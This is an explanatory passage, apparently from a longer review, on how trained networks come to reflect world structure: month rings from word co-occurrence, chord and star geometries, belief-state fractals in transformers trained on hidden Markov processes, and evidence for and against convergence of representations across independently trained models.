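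This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". December and January therefore have similar associations with other words, even if the table contains no direct link between the two months. In a smaller test, Karkada and colleagues kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with no links between months, and recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order.

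They explain this with a model in which the time of year is a hidden variable t. Each word i has a favourite season tᵢ, and its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words otherwise occur independently, averaging over the year makes the association between two words depend only on the gap between their favourite seasons. The whole seasonal vocabulary then forms a large circulant table. Its leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries for the months makes little difference.

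### Chords and stars

The twelve shifts of the calendar form a group, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. Storan and colleagues prove a similar result for other groups. If a group's transformations leave the co-occurrence table unchanged, the group determines which wave-like patterns can appear in the word vectors, and how the words are used determines which of those patterns are strongest.

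Their first new example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The transformations are transposition, which moves every note by the same amount, and inversion, which swaps major and minor chords. A table that respects this symmetry exactly needs only 19 different numbers instead of 300, and it accounts for 82% of the variation in the measured table. The strongest pattern goes round five times for every twelve semitones, so chords seven semitones, or a fifth, apart end up next to each other. Musicians call this arrangement the circle of fifths. It differs from the order of the keyboard because Bach's chords tend to occur near others a fifth away.

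The second example is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported earlier in 2026 that 188 stars and constellations lie on a sphere in the activations of several language models. Storan and colleagues show that in five of seven models, the activations also contain the finer wave patterns that the theory predicts for a sphere. They also found that in four guides to observing the stars, totaling only 131,000 words, objects close together in the sky tend to occur close together in the text. Word vectors built from these co-occurrences point roughly in the right directions, with an average cosine of 0.55, where 1 is perfect and shuffled names give 0.22. The largest language model reached 0.92. Simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would match it.

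The guides are not fully independent evidence for the sphere, because the way Storan and colleagues selected them favoured books that would show it. They chose the guides from 24 astronomy books because the guides' word counts correlated with distances in the sky. About one book in twenty would pass this test by chance, so only about one of the 24 would be expected to pass, but four did.

The type of text clearly matters. The Wikipedia sample that produced the ring of months is about 130 times as long as the four guides, but its counts had almost no correlation with positions in the sky. The sphere also shows only how the sky looks from the earth. Two stars side by side on it may be hundreds of light years apart, and nobody could work out that distance from the sphere.

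### Text or world

One possible reading of these results is that the geometry is a property of the text. One can calculate the ring of months from word counts alone, without a network or thermometer readings. Similarly, in word vectors from Wikipedia, the years from 1700 to 2020 form a smooth curve except for kinks at the two world wars. People have written far more about the war years, although time passed at the same rate during them.

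The other reading is that the word counts have this symmetry because the seasons do. In their explanation, Karkada and colleagues start with the time of year and derive the word counts from it. Their test with number words also answers part of the sceptic's argument, since the ring did not appear when the helper words were unrelated to the seasons.

The two readings describe different parts of one causal chain, which runs from the seasons to what people do and write, then to word counts and vectors. The static-vector control can therefore weaken the claim about the model without weakening the claim about the world. If averaged word vectors already contain half of the variation in coordinates, a good probe score is weak evidence that a transformer has built a map. The score is no weaker as evidence about the places, because two very different methods have then found the same pattern in text,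 although both depend on what people chose to write.

Language models also arrange the days of the week in a circle, but this circle comes from a human convention, the seven-day week. Someone who knew nothing about the calendar and saw only the two circles could not tell which had an astronomical cause. The seasonal words help distinguish them, because they connect the months to snow and beaches as well as to each other.

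The inferences we can draw from the ring depend on which link of the chain they use. We can estimate a withheld month's temperature in Sydney from the temperatures of neighbouring months, as in the clock-face example, because the seasons follow the same order in both hemispheres. But if we used the association between "ski" and "December" to decide which months are cold there, we would be wrong by half a year.

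### When a correspondence counts as a representation

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks when a match between a model's activations and the world counts as representing the world. If a model succeeds because its activations match the statistics of text, and those statistics happen to match the world too, the model may represent nothing beyond text.

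Williams applies a type of theory on which a system represents something only if it exploits the correspondence. This involves two conditions, the first of which is that later processing must respond to the internal relations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found some evidence of this. They took a vector from a language model's activations as it answered "Warsaw" for the capital of Poland, then added it at a point where the model would otherwise have produced "China". The model produced "Beijing" instead. The method often worked for other countries but had no effect in 37% of cases.

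The second condition is that the model's success must depend on how closely its internal structure matches the thing represented. Williams argues that a model's training determines what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because that is what people would write. The same answer would be a failure for a model also trained on human ratings of how truthful its answers are, because its training rewarded true answers.

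The two types of training differ less than this suggests, because people rate an answer by what they believe. In the example, most of them would still believe that Warsaw was the capital, so their ratings would reward the old answer too.

Williams proposes an experiment to find out which correspondence a model uses. Researchers would adjust the model's activations to match the real structure more closely, then adjust them to match the text statistics more closely, and compare how each change affects its success. The test needs cases where the real structure and the text statistics differ. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra.

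In 2023, Chen and colleagues shifted two language models' activations for a city towards or away from the values that a probe associated with its true coordinates. Shifting them away made the models noticeably worse at naming the city's country, while shifting them closer helped only a little. This is evidence that the models use something related to location. But Williams points out that they did not try the corresponding shift towards the text statistics. Chen and colleagues also counted true answers as successes, although both models had been trained only to predict text.

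The full comparison might be easier to run with dates. The kinks at the world wars are a known difference between the calendar and the text, so researchers could straighten the curve of years in a model's activations and test whether the model gets better or worse at calculating the number of years between two events.

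## The geometry of beliefs about a hidden process

In most of the cases so far, researchers had to guess which structure to look for in a network, and those who labelled Othello discs as black and white guessed wrong. For sequences generated by a hidden process, a mathematical theory of prediction specifies the structure in advance. Experiments that find this structure in networks are therefore some of the best evidence that successful learners represent real structure.

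### Updating a belief

A hidden Markov process has a set of states that nobody observes. At each step it emits a visible symbol and either moves to another state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the symbols can calculate how likely the process is to be in each state. The resulting list of probabilities, one for each state, is the observer's belief.

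Suppose a process has two states. State A emits a 1 with probability 0.8 and state B with probability 0.3, and otherwise they emit a 0. After each symbol, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9. If an observer starts with even odds and sees a 1, Bayes's rule gives

P(A | 1) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.727

The process may then change state, so the belief in A for the next step is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 ≈ 0.682. The next symbol will be a 1 with probability 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 ≈ 0.641.

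The belief in A depends on the order of the symbols, not just on the number of 1s. It is 0.404 after a 1 followed by a 0, and 0.505 after a 0 followed by a 1.

For any number of states, write the belief as a row of probabilities η. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After the symbol x, the new belief is

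η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

### How beliefs form a fractal

A belief about two states is a single number, since the two probabilities add up to 1. The numbers that can occur are easier to see when the symbols are more informative and the states less persistent. Suppose A emits a 1 with probability 0.9, B emits a 1 with probability 0.1, and each state persists with probability 0.7. Starting from even odds, the belief in A is always between 0.624 and 0.680 after a 1 and between 0.320 and 0.376 after a 0, so after the first symbol it never falls between 0.376 and 0.624.

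The symbol before last splits the upper band into 0.624–0.638 and 0.675–0.680, and each earlier symbol splits the pieces again. What remains is a fractal, a set with gaps at every scale. (In the first example the two bands overlap, so there are no gaps.)

A belief about three states is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre stands for equal odds. Updating on a symbol maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy of itself. With three symbols there are three copies, each of which contains three smaller ones, and so on.

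Researchers often use a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, each with its own symbol. In the standard version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

### What a good predictor has to distinguish

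This research is based on computational mechanics. The theory's central argument is that if two histories imply different probabilities for the future, they will sooner or later require different predictions, and a predictor that has merged them will do worse than it could have. The best possible prediction therefore requires distinguishing all such histories, which beliefs about the hidden state do.

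This applies even when the next prediction is the same. For example, a process might emit two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was, but a predictor needs to remember the first bit to get the third right.

For the same reason, a good predictor of Othello moves has to distinguish boards that allow the same replies now but different moves later.

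The argument from training is closer to a proof here than it was for the ring of months, where it was an inference to the best explanation. But it has two gaps when applied to transformers. It applies most directly to networks that carry a summary from one step to the next, whereas a transformer has access to the earlier symbols. It also doesn't show that the beliefs must appear in a form that a linear probe can read.

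### The fractal in a trained transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether trained transformers contain this structure anyway. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3. They calculated the correct belief for every possible input and used linear regression to predict it from the network's 64 activations at each position. The predicted beliefs reproduced the fractal in fine detail.

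A regression on 64 numbers might produce a fractal by accident, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training and became more accurate as the network's predictions improved. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

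Mess3 is a fairly easy case, however. If b is the probability that the belief assigns to a state, the probability that the next symbol is that state's own symbol is 0.114 + 0.659b. A plot of the correct next-symbol probabilities therefore shows the same fractal at about two-thirds of the size. The network was trained to output these probabilities, so the fractal isn't "emergent" in the sense that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed.

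The process with two random bits is a better test because many of its 36 possible beliefs imply the same next-symbol probabilities. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these beliefs. These distances matched those between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched those between next-symbol probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions that its next prediction did not need. The full structure appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

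The linear form was also a discovery, because perfect prediction doesn't require it. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

### A different fractal halfway through

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a transformer calculates the beliefs. They trained single-layer transformers, in which attention gathers information from earlier positions and a small network then processes each position separately. The activations formed the fractal of beliefs after the small network, but a different fractal just before it.

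The reason is that Bayes's rule multiplies pieces of evidence in order, while attention adds them up. The natural additive substitute starts from the initial belief. For each symbol, it adds the change that the symbol would cause on its own, reduced according to how long ago the symbol appeared.

In the first two-state example, a single 1 raises the belief in A by 0.182, and this effect shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each step. After four 1s in a row, the additive method gives

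0.5 + 0.182 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) ≈ 1.04

which is impossible for a probability. The correct belief is 0.841. The second part of the layer has to bend such sums into the right shape.

For Mess3, this account predicts that attention fades by a factor of 1 − 3x per step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. The trained networks followed this closely. If x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so a symbol's effect should switch sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative, so a network with one attention unit should fail to represent the beliefs fully, and it did. Adding a second unit, which could supply the negative contributions, let the network represent them fully.

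The intermediate fractal matched the predictions best when the symbols were moderately informative, and the match became gradually worse outside that range. Even so, this many confirmed details are hard to explain as coincidence. The intermediate fractal is intricate and reproducible, so someone looking at the network without such a theory could mistake it for the fractal of correct beliefs about the source. In fact, it results from the source and the design of attention together.

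### Reading beliefs and changing them

Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the activations. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did so with the same trained network. They fitted probes to the activations just before the output, shifted the activations along the directions that the probes had found, and checked whether the predictions changed as the new belief implied. These are the mean squared errors:

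| How they found the directions | Error in reading beliefs | Error in predictions after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Training for successful interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression read the beliefs most accurately, but shifting the activations along its directions hardly affected the output. The explanation lies in how regression assigns weights. When directions in the activations vary independently, each gets the weight

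w = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is its covariance with the belief, v is its variance and n is the number of examples. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero, so a direction that hardly varies can get a huge weight even if the network ignores it. Ridge regression uses a positive λ, which prevents this.

The network contains directions that steer its predictions correctly, so the claim about the model still holds. But a regression like the one that produced the original picture probably found the wrong directions. The intervention also can't separate beliefs from next-symbol probabilities, because in Mess3 one determines the other.

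### Untrained networks and recent symbols

A more basic objection is that beliefs may be readable even from an untrained network. In many processes, recent symbols largely determine the belief, and an untrained transformer still carries information about those symbols. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested this using processes with four hidden states and six symbols, varying how much the symbols revealed about the state. After training, every network came close to the best possible predictions.

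Probes recovered the beliefs well, with an R² of 0.925 when the symbols were most revealing and 0.777 when they were least revealing. But the controls did about as well or better. The table gives the divergence between recovered and true beliefs, where lower is better:

| How revealing the symbols were | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
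| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hardly | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The high R² is therefore not evidence that training created a representation of beliefs in these networks. This doesn't overturn the Mess3 result, in which the fractal became clearer during training.

In other tests, training made some difference. Abdullah X grouped the activations into four clusters and compared the movements between clusters with the true movements between hidden states. Training improved the match only when the symbols revealed a moderate amount about the hidden state. When they revealed a lot, the untrained network did almost as well, and when they revealed hardly anything, neither network did better than shuffled labels. Swapping in activations from a different cluster changed the trained network's predictions more than swapping within a cluster, but this difference almost vanished when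 the symbols revealed the least.

### Language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved from small networks to six openly available language models. They filled prompts with 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", from one of 40 hidden processes. The models had to work out the process from the prompt while keeping track of its state. For each combination of model and process, linear probes at the best layer recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

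In two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered the beliefs more accurately from the activations than was possible from the exact next-symbol probabilities, so the activations contained information beyond the next prediction. When the researchers replaced the belief in a model's activations with another, the model's predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied. Inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect.

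Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that they chose processes that language models predict well. They also note that changing a belief usually changes the next-symbol probabilities, so the change in probabilities may be responsible for the shift. The probes also scored surprisingly high on sequences with only short-range patterns, so part of the R² does not come from tracking a hidden state.

Strings of letters are still far from ordinary text. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies language models' beliefs about numerical quantities and leaves natural language as an open problem. Nobody knows the hidden process behind English, so a model's beliefs about it can't be compared with the correct ones.

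Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got round this by adding a hidden process to text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, which subtly changed its word choice. The direction in use was the hidden state. At each word or word piece, it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. Jerpelea then trained a new model on the text alone.

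A probe on the new model recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The state it rated most likely was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the whole process. However, a control model trained on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the eight states rather than from knowing how they follow one another.

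The arrangement of the states gave clearer evidence. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only the text before the first change of state, so that traces of a neighbouring state could not create a ring. The true order fitted the averages best of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states in a circle, but ranked near the middle in the control model.

The two models learned from text with the same eight states, so the difference is good evidence that the order in the source produced the order in the model. But the effect is modest. The true order accounted for 38% of the variation among the eight averages, while the average over all possible orders is always 2/7, or about 29%.

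In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for beliefs in a language model reading ordinary text, without planting anything. The search found 13 groups of features whose activity formed a triangle or a tetrahedron. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted the model's next word better than any single feature in the group did. None of the randomly assembled groups passed this test, but there were only three of them, so this is weak evidence. If luck determined which five of the 16 groups passed, all five would be among the 13 about 29% of the time. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and does not claim to have confirmed that the positions are beliefs.

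### Different processes with the same observations

The theory shows that an optimal predictor must distinguish histories with different futures. But different processes can produce the same observations, so a predictor can be optimal without having identified the hidden process.

The first two-state example has such a twin, with states C and D. The table gives the probability of each combination of symbol and next state:

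| Current state | 1, then A or C | 1, then B or D | 0, then A or C | 0, then B or D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

State A emits a 1 with probability 0.80, but state C does so with probability 0.75. Yet if both processes start with even odds, every sequence of symbols has the same probability under either. Two 1s in a row, for example, have probability 0.3525 in both cases. The beliefs are related by

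belief in A = 0.1 + 0.8 × belief in C

A linear probe that recovers one therefore recovers the other with the same R². The observations determine how the possible beliefs are arranged, up to this kind of stretching, but not which point would represent certainty about a hidden state.

As Shai and colleagues point out, infinitely many hidden processes generate any given sequence of observations. They expect networks to learn the geometry of a minimal version, one without redundant states. Minimality rules out some alternatives, but A and B are no more minimal than C and D.

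The two descriptions predict the same further symbols unless someone interferes with the source. If an engineer could lock the process in its first state, 80% of the symbols would be 1s according to one description and 75% according to the other. Similarly, Kepler's and Newton's descriptions of a single planet's orbit gave different predictions only when something changed the system.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences from two simulated agents that react to each other. The networks represented beliefs about each agent in a separate part of the activation space, and the researchers could change one without changing the other. One might naturally conclude that such a network has learned that there are two agents.

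But Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, just as it was always possible to arrange names on a clock face. The description is more compact for some processes than for others. If each agent has three internal states and the second can take three actions, separate beliefs about the agents need 10 dimensions, while a single belief about all the combinations needs 26. A network that uses only 10 dimensions shows that the data can be predicted compactly, which is a real property of the data, but it doesn't show that the source physically consists of two agents.

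Except for Levinson's search, these experiments also relied on a process the researchers already knew, because they needed it to calculate the correct beliefs. A good probe score would not have been enough to identify the process. Balcells and colleagues took sequences from one process and calculated the beliefs of an observer who wrongly assumed a related process with different probabilities. Probes could often recover these mistaken beliefs too, and more accurately than the relationship between the two sets of beliefs would explain.

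Someone studying an unfamiliar source would therefore have to compare candidate processes by how well they predict new observations. This doesn't require looking inside a network, although doing so might help them choose which candidates to try.

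## Agreement between independently trained models

When nobody knows what process produced the data, researchers cannot compare a network's internal structure with the correct one, but they can compare networks with each other. If networks of different designs, trained on different data, arrange the same items in the same way, their agreement may be evidence about the items themselves.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

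*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality" as they become larger and more capable. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall and take them for the real world. Here the shadows are the training data. A photograph of a lighthouse and a sentence about it are very different data about the same lighthouse. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the project began in early 2023, when researchers knew that larger networks trained on more data did better at many tasks, but not why.

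Two networks rarely use the same coordinates, or even the same number of dimensions, so Huh and colleagues compared which items lie close together in each. For every item i, they listed its k nearest neighbours in space A and in space B, and averaged the share that the two lists have in common:

S = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

One test compared a vision model with a language model using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For a picture of a lighthouse, the test finds the ten nearest pictures in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to the lighthouse's caption in the language model. If only a harbour and a ferry appear in both lists, the lighthouse scores 2/10.

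Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training task and training data. The models that did well on the most visual tasks had similar neighbourhoods, while the weak ones varied more. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbourhoods matched those of vision models, including those trained without any text. These scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1, though, and the researchers left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

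Researchers can compare two networks by stitching them, which means joining the first layers of one to the later layers of the other. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi did this with two vision networks trained on different collections of pictures. They trained only an affine map at the join, and the combined network still performed well.

### Learning how often events occur together

The hypothesis also has a mathematical argument behind it, which Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, summarise. It treats the world as a series of separate events and applies to contrastive learners. Such a learner receives two observations and has to tell whether they occurred close together or whether someone picked them separately at random. If half the pairs are of each kind, Bayes's rule gives the odds that observations a and b really occurred together as

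P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))

The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It measures much the same thing as the co-occurrence table behind the ring of months. A learner that scores each pair by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products does best when

f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b)

up to a constant, provided that vectors with these products exist.

If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same picture or the same sentence, then two pictures occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the corresponding sentences. A model trained on the pictures and a model trained on the sentences therefore have the same target table of products. That table determines a set of vectors except for rotations and reflections, so the two learned spaces should have the same shape.

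Real observations do not meet this condition. Suppose lightning occurs in 1% of minutes, thunder in 1%, and both in 0.5%. They occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts, which gives a PMI of about 3.9. Now suppose people who write about the weather always mention lightning, but mention thunder only when it comes with lightning. Their text then records thunder in only 0.5% of minutes, so the ratio rises to 100 and the PMI to about 4.6. A model trained on sound and video would learn a PMI of 3.9, and a model trained on this text would learn 4.6, even if both learned their data perfectly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

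*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that a separate function generates each type of data from a common hidden space. It points out that most methods for aligning representations implicitly assume such a process. Finding an alignment with one of these methods therefore doesn't test the assumption.

### The argument from agreement

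The argument from agreement starts from the fact that a network could arrange its activations in many ways and still do its job. Training begins from random parameters, and the designs, tasks and data vary. If the arrangement depended only on the peculiarities of each network, two networks would rarely place the same items close together. They do so much more often than expected by chance, and the effect is stronger among more capable networks. Something common to all of them must have constrained the outcome, and the obvious candidate is the world that produced their data.

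This argument is stronger than one based on a single network. It answers Newman's objection, because the captions pair the items in advance and nobody chooses the relations afterwards. It also offers a way to address the problem that several incompatible explanations can fit one small network. Huh and colleagues argue that each additional task rules out some of the representations that would work for fewer tasks, so few remain for a network that has to perform many tasks.

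Some of the agreement is detailed enough to match pictures to words without captions. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues used only the similarities within each space to match ten picture categories to ten words, choosing among 3,628,800 possible pairings. The method classified 51.1% of the pictures in a standard set correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Ramidi and Scharp also cite recordings of brain activity in people and macaque monkeys looking at the same 92 pictures. The patterns of similarity between pictures were related in the two species, although the monkeys had not learned from captions.

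### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, has proposed a reason to expect agreement that would cover people as well as networks. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the physical world allows compact summaries, and that a wide variety of learners will settle on roughly the same ones. He calls such a summary a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given the summary, the parts of the system are approximately independent of one another.
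- **Redundancy:** anyone can recover the summary from any single part.

Suppose a box contains two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone takes out a coin and tosses it 100 times, and we treat the first 50 tosses as one part and the last 50 as the other. The identity of the coin is a natural latent, because once we know it, the first half gives no further information about the second, and either half is enough to identify the coin almost with certainty. The complete list of the first 50 results meets the mediation condition but not redundancy, because we can't work it out from the last 50. The fact that there were 100 tosses is redundant but doesn't mediate, because even when we know it, the two halves still carry information about each other.

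Two learners who assign the same probabilities to the tosses cannot disagree much about natural latents. Let Λ₁ and Λ₂ be their summaries in the exact case. If Λ₂ is redundant, we can calculate it from either half of the tosses and always get the same result. If Λ₁ mediates, the two halves are independent given Λ₁, and so are the two results. Independent results that always agree cannot vary, so once we know Λ₁, we know Λ₂. If both summaries meet both conditions, each determines the other. Wentworth's theorem extends this to conditions that hold only approximately.

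The theorem does not establish whether a system has a natural latent, and the answer can depend on how we divide the system into parts. If every toss counts as a separate part, redundancy fails, because a single toss identifies the coin only 90% of the time. Temperature is a good candidate for a natural latent in a gas that has settled in a sealed container, but before the gas settles, the two ends have different temperatures and no single temperature describes the gas. Whether the important quantities in nature meet the two conditions is an empirical question. The theorem also requires both learners to agree about the probabilities of the same data, which a model of pictures and a model of text do not.

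### Agreement by chance

Even unrelated spaces share some neighbours. If each of n items has k neighbours in each space, the expected score is

k/(n − 1)

With 1,000 items and 10 neighbours each, two unrelated spaces would score about 1% (10/999) on average. This score varies by only about 0.1 of a percentage point from one unrelated pair to another, unless a few items are near neighbours of many others. A score of 16% therefore can't be an accident, but it still means that the two lists of ten share fewer than two items on average.

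Other measures can give high scores to unrelated representations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the inner products between all pairs of items, so it reflects their overall arrangement and not just which items are neighbours. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors in d dimensions, its expected value is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 items, that is 0.09 in 100 dimensions, 0.5 in 1,000 and 0.8 in 4,000. Activations in real networks are less evenly spread, which reduces the effect, but larger networks tend to have wider layers, so they still tend to score higher even when their representations are no more similar.

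Larger networks also have more layers. Nobody knows beforehand which layers of two models correspond, so researchers commonly compare every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average for the 12-layer networks and about 3.5 for the 48-layer networks. The layers of one network resemble each other, so the true increase is smaller, but it still makes deeper networks look more alike. If the neighbour score averages 1% by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the best score for the 48-layer networks would be about 1.35% at most.

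### Calibrated scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects at once:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and record the highest.
2. Shuffle the items in one of the models, so that the captions no longer belong to their pictures.
3. Calculate all the scores again and record the highest.
4. Repeat this many times and find a threshold c that the recorded values exceed only rarely, for example 5% of the time.
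5. If the original score T is above c, replace it with (T − c)/(1 − c). Otherwise, replace it with zero.

A neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.015 would become 0.147 after calibration, and a CKA score of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.5 would become 0.10.

When Gröger and colleagues applied this to vision and language models, the rise in global similarity with model size largely disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained significant, but the models did not converge when the comparison included how far away those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, on which networks converge only on which inputs are near each other. The loss of the global trend means only that larger models do not clearly have more in common globally than smaller ones. The models could still have some global structure in common.

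Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, explain how models can agree on which items are close together but not on the distances between them. They suggest that different models assign the same attributes to each item. Each model gives every attribute a direction and represents an item as a weighted sum of its attributes' directions. A lighthouse and a harbour both have attributes to do with coasts and ships, so they are close together in any good model, but the distance between them depends on the weights, which vary with the model's design and training.

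The models also agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, as a statistical error would, so a word four times as common would have about half the disagreement. This suggests that some of the remaining disagreement comes from limited data and would shrink with more.

Bangachev and colleagues doubt that random-vector calculations explain why wide models look alike. In their experiments, attribute directions interfered with each other less in wider spaces, which could make wide models genuinely more similar. This is a fair objection to the explanation, but a weaker one to calibrating by shuffling, which uses the models' actual vectors and does not assume they are random.

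### Relations and distances

The measures used to compare local and global agreement also differ in what they record. The neighbour score records only which items are related, while CKA also depends on how large the similarities are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated this difference from the one between local and global agreement.

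For a global measure that ignores distances, they used the minimum spanning tree. To build it, one links the closest pair of items, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. With n items, this gives n − 1 links that connect everything. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. Two unrelated trees of 1,000 items would share about 2 of their 999 links.

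After calibration, this score also generally rose with the models' capability. The researchers conclude that agreement about relations extends beyond neighbourhoods to global structure. However, the tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are as local as any that the neighbour score counts. A higher score could therefore come mostly from local agreement.

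They then gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. After putting both sets of distances on a common scale, the weight is

exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

where a smaller τ is stricter. As they made τ smaller, the scores fell and the trend with capability flattened out, both locally and globally.

How much this shows depends on τ. If a link is 20% longer in one model than in the other, its weight is 0.83 at the tolerant setting of τ = 1 but practically zero at the moderate setting of τ = 0.01. At the strict setting of τ = 0.0001, even a 1% difference makes the weight practically zero. The results therefore show that the models do not agree on precise distances, but they do not rule out rough agreement.

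Whether models agree only on order or also on distances affects what anyone can infer from the structure they share. The order of the months is enough to estimate a withheld month's temperature from the two months beside it, but predicting how far a thirteenth town lies from nine others requires distances, for which the evidence of convergence is weakest.

### Joining two world models

Similar neighbourhoods do not guarantee that one network could use another's activations. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, using networks that predict what a simulated scene will look like after an action. Each system had a fixed image encoder and a six-layer predictor. The encoders came from four existing vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP, MAE and ResNet, an older convolutional network.

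Over ten rounds of training, the neighbourhoods in the SigLIP and MAE predictors became more like those in a DINOv2 predictor in most of the five environments, while those in the ResNet predictor stayed very different. The similarity usually dropped after the first round and then often rose again by the tenth, so the predictors had not simply copied it from their encoders, which were already somewhat alike before training. With longer training, the similarity sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

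The researchers then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. They trained only two small networks, one at the join and one at the output, and used the combined predictor to plan a route to a goal. These are the success rates in two environments:

| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
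| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

On their own, the DINOv2 and SigLIP systems both succeeded every time in PointMaze, and 90% and 86% of the time, respectively, in Wall. The stitched versions perform somewhat worse, but most still work. The small networks at the join and the output may account for part of this success, since they are non-linear and learn from data. They evidently cannot account for all of it, because MAE's first layers failed badly in Wall even with these networks.

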